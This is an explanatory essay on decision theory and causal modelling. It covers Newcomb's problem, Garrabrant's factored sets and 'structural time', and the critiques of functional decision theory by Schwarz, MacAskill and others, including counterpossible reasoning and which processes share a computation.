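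MacDermott and colleagues also ask how an agent could learn the model it needs. An agent using evidential theory could watch similar agents. One using causal theory could randomly assign actions to similar agents, provided the predictor could not foresee the assignments, and one using updateless causal theory could randomly assign decision rules. Nobody can yet say, even in principle, what experiment would work for functional theory. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless evidential theory, which needs only observations, is probably an adequate substitute for functional theory.

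The transparent boxes can also easily produce a cycle in the graph. Suppose the predictor predicts the agent's decision, and the agent's rule is to take one box only if the second box is empty. Every prediction is then wrong, and the prediction and the decision depend on each other. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this cycle by making the prediction depend on the agent's rule, including what the agent would do on seeing a full box.

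### Agency and loops in time

Loops like this were part of Garrabrant's motive for developing factored sets. *Saving Time*, an essay he wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), starts from the idea that time is causality, since arrows in causal graphs go from earlier things to later ones. An agent seems to break this order, and Garrabrant's shortest definition of agency is "time travel". An agent chooses an action by modeling the consequences of its options, so in a sense the later consequence causes the earlier action.

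In Newcomb's problem, the box is physically filled before the decision, but the decision seems to come first. One could distinguish two orders, one for physics and one for agents. Garrabrant thinks there are several systems of time, but that distinguishing them doesn't remove every loop. For example, suppose two programs read each other's source code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Both find a proof and cooperate. Each program's cooperation seems to cause the other's, and there is no more reason to put one first than the other.

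Garrabrant hopes to remove the loops by placing an abstract version of a thing at a different time from the detailed version:

- In an ordinary choice, an abstract model of the consequences comes before the action, which comes before the actual consequences.
- In Newcomb's problem, an abstract model of the action comes before the filling of the box.
- For the two programs, an abstract proof of cooperation comes before the programs actually run.

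Causal graphs can't easily express this. Let D be which boxes Andy takes, and let F be everything about how he takes them, including which hand he uses. The argument runs as follows:

1. D is an exact function of F, so the natural arrow runs from F to D. That puts the abstract version last, when the hope was to put it first.
2. One could draw the arrow from D to F instead, and another from D to the box.
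3. But one can always compute which boxes Andy took from the details, so nothing prevents adding a second copy, D′, with an arrow from F. It always equals D and adds no new freedom to the model.
4. Nothing then prevents swapping the two copies, so that D′ comes before the box and D comes last.

We couldn't tell from any record which copy belongs where, because the two columns would be identical. We couldn't tell from an experiment either, since nobody can change which boxes Andy took while leaving everything he did the same. The same problem came up with body mass index. The claim that the abstract action came first therefore depends only on which copy got which name.

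### How far factored spaces meet the hope

Factored spaces handle the two copies well. The example needs three factors: D is which boxes Andy takes, H is which hand he uses, and N is whether the predictor makes a mistake. The abstract action has history {D}, the box has history {D, N}, and the detailed action has history {D, H}. The abstract action is therefore strictly earlier than both the box and the detailed action, as Garrabrant hoped. D′ is not a problem because exact copies count as one variable in this theory, which leaves nothing to swap.

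The box is not earlier than the detailed action here, because the predictor's mistakes don't affect how Andy moves. But if the boxes are transparent and Andy gasps whenever he sees a million dollars, the detailed action has the history {D, H, N}, and the full order is abstract action, then box, then detailed action.

In a section marked as speculative, Garrabrant suggests treating an agent's model of a decision's effects as a coarser version of the world after the decision. The model could then come before the decision, and the decision before its effects. But a coarser version of a variable is never later than the variable itself. For example, whether Andy wins more than half a million dollars is no later than the exact amount he wins, even if he has never thought about money, so this ordering is not evidence that he used the coarser variable to decide.

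A model that can be wrong is also not a coarser version of what happens: the mouse expected cheese on the right and sometimes found none. For such an agent, the ordinary graph Evidence → Expectation → Choice → Outcome has no loop. The new order is needed only where the model and the outcome can never disagree.

The same section defines an agent as observing a fact when the agent's choice is structurally independent of the fact and, if the fact is false, of everything the agent cares about. With transparent boxes, the contents depend on D, so by this definition Andy doesn't observe them, even though he can see the money. This fits the updateless theories, which don't condition on the contents either.

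Garrabrant also proposes a test for when a "what if" question has a clear answer. A variable passes, and is called counterfactable, if its value determines every factor in its history. D passes, and changing it changes the box too. The box fails because it could be full in two cases, either when Andy takes one box and the predictor was right or when he takes both and the predictor was wrong. "What if the box had been full?" is therefore ambiguous in the same way as "set the total gain to 20" was for the amplifier.

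We can replace D with two factors, Andy's predisposition and a rare lapse that makes him do the opposite. His act depends on both, but the box's contents depend only on the predisposition and the predictor's mistakes. Changing the act through the predisposition therefore also changes the contents, as in functional decision theory, while changing it through a lapse does not, as in causal decision theory. The act is not counterfactable in this model, so the model gives no reason to prefer either theory. With D as a single factor, only the first kind of change is possible, so the choice of factors can settle in advance how many boxes Andy should take.

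### A fixed answer has an empty history

D could take two values in these models, but the product of 678 and 987 is 669,186 with probability one. A constant has an empty history, so the product is structurally independent of every variable, including itself.

Suppose stray radiation occasionally makes each calculator show a wrong digit. The history of each display then contains only that calculator's own faults, so the two histories don't overlap. In a long record of this one sum, both displays would nearly always show 669,186, and errors on one would be independent of errors on the other, so there would be no dependence for a computation node to explain.

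A decision is likewise a constant if a fixed program makes it from a fixed input. It comes before everything that varies in structural time, including the filling of the box, in the same way that the product of 678 and 987 does.

Yudkowsky distinguishes an algorithm from a computation. "Multiply by 987" is an algorithm, and its output depends on the input. "678 × 987" is a computation with only one output. One way to make the product a variable is to let the input change. If an office sends both calculators a new multiplication each day, the product varies, and the displays vary with it. But the day's problem is then an ordinary common cause of the displays, and the product is constant again for anyone who knows the problem and can do the multiplication. The product is an exact summary of the problem, as the lamp was of the river level, so we cannot tell from the records whether a separate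 node for the product belongs between the problem and the displays.

The other way is to model a person's uncertainty about the result. A factor with the values 669,186 and 669,168, each with probability one half, belongs to the histories of both displays and makes them match. This gives the right bets, but the model assigns half the probability to mathematically impossible outcomes, and the factor disappears as soon as the person does the calculation.

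Such factors are also hard to choose, because they must be independent, but mathematical facts often imply one another. Someone unsure of both 678 × 987 and 678 × 988 shouldn't give each its own factor, since the second product is the first plus 678. Picking the right factors requires knowing which results follow from which, and the person is uncertain about that too.

Garrabrant had considered inferring a causal order among mathematical statements from logical induction, a method of assigning them probabilities before anyone has proved or refuted them. The 2021 paper says that factored sets come closer to allowing this than causal graphs do, but are "far from ready". One obstacle is the pattern formed by two fair coins and whether they match, which no factored space fits. This pattern is probably common among mathematical statements, since someone who can't calculate two distant digits of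 π might treat each digit's being odd or even as a separate coin toss.

### Supposing that a function had a different output

Functional decision theory needs more than a good model of uncertainty, because an agent using it must consider what would happen if a mathematical function had an output that it does not have. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If the function recommended two boxes, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. And if the agent makes this supposition while remaining certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which rule it out, its probabilities are no longer coherent.

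Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about statements that may turn out to be impossible. This is a fair reply for an agent that doesn't yet know what it will do. But the agent in their worked example is almost certain, before choosing, that it will take one box, and it still has to consider what would happen if it took two. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* discusses one approach based on graphs and another based on searching for proofs. Neither became an accepted solution, and the 2017 paper still lists the problem as open.

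Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be mathematical. Andy could instead suppose that he is the kind of agent who takes one box, which doesn't contradict arithmetic. This is close to intervening on his decision rule. That is enough for Newcomb's problem, but in the twins' case it leaves open whether the other agent's rule should change too.

### When two processes run the same computation

A computation node also requires a fact about which processes share it. The philosopher MacAskill denies in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is such a fact. Suppose a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary calculator shows none, and no sign wherever the ordinary one shows a minus. The two machines are physically the same whether the sign has its usual meaning, in which case they compute different functions, or means "positive" in that country, in which case they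 compute the same function in different notation.

This example poses little problem for forecasting, because either display can be inferred from the other whatever the sign means, and in a factored space a number and its negative are the same variable. The wider objection is harder to answer. Most accounts of computation rely on a map from physical states to computational ones, and many maps are usually available. MacAskill imagines that, under one of them, some process in the US economy happens to match the agent's decision procedure. The agent would then have to suppose that its choice changes the economy too. Sutter and colleagues found maps from even randomly weighted networks to an algorithm, which suggests that this worry is not far-fetched.

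Many predictors don't run the agent's computation. If Scots tend to take one box and the English two, a predictor could do better than chance by asking where someone is from. On the most natural reading, functional decision theory treats this case like the lesion and recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill adds that cases could range gradually from a lesion to a full simulation, and that the theory's advice would have to switch abruptly somewhere in that range.

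Yudkowsky had already argued that a prediction need not copy a computation step by step. As a schoolboy, Carl Friedrich Gauss found the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one at a time. Similarly, a predictor might simulate Andy in rooms of every colour except green, find that 999 in 1,000 of the copies take one box, and conclude that Andy will do the same in a green room. The green-room example extends the idea to similar computations but leaves open how similar they must be.

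Abram Demski, who works on related theories, replied to MacAskill that functional decision theory was partly meant as an umbrella term, so some of the vagueness was deliberate. Demski had also suggested that its supporters could accept taking both boxes when the predictor knows only something like the agent's nationality. On the deeper question of which processes share a computation, Demski answered that other decision theories face similar problems when agents are computer programs. Evidential decision theory, for example, has trouble with a program that can prove what it will do, because the program then has to condition on actions it knows it won't take.
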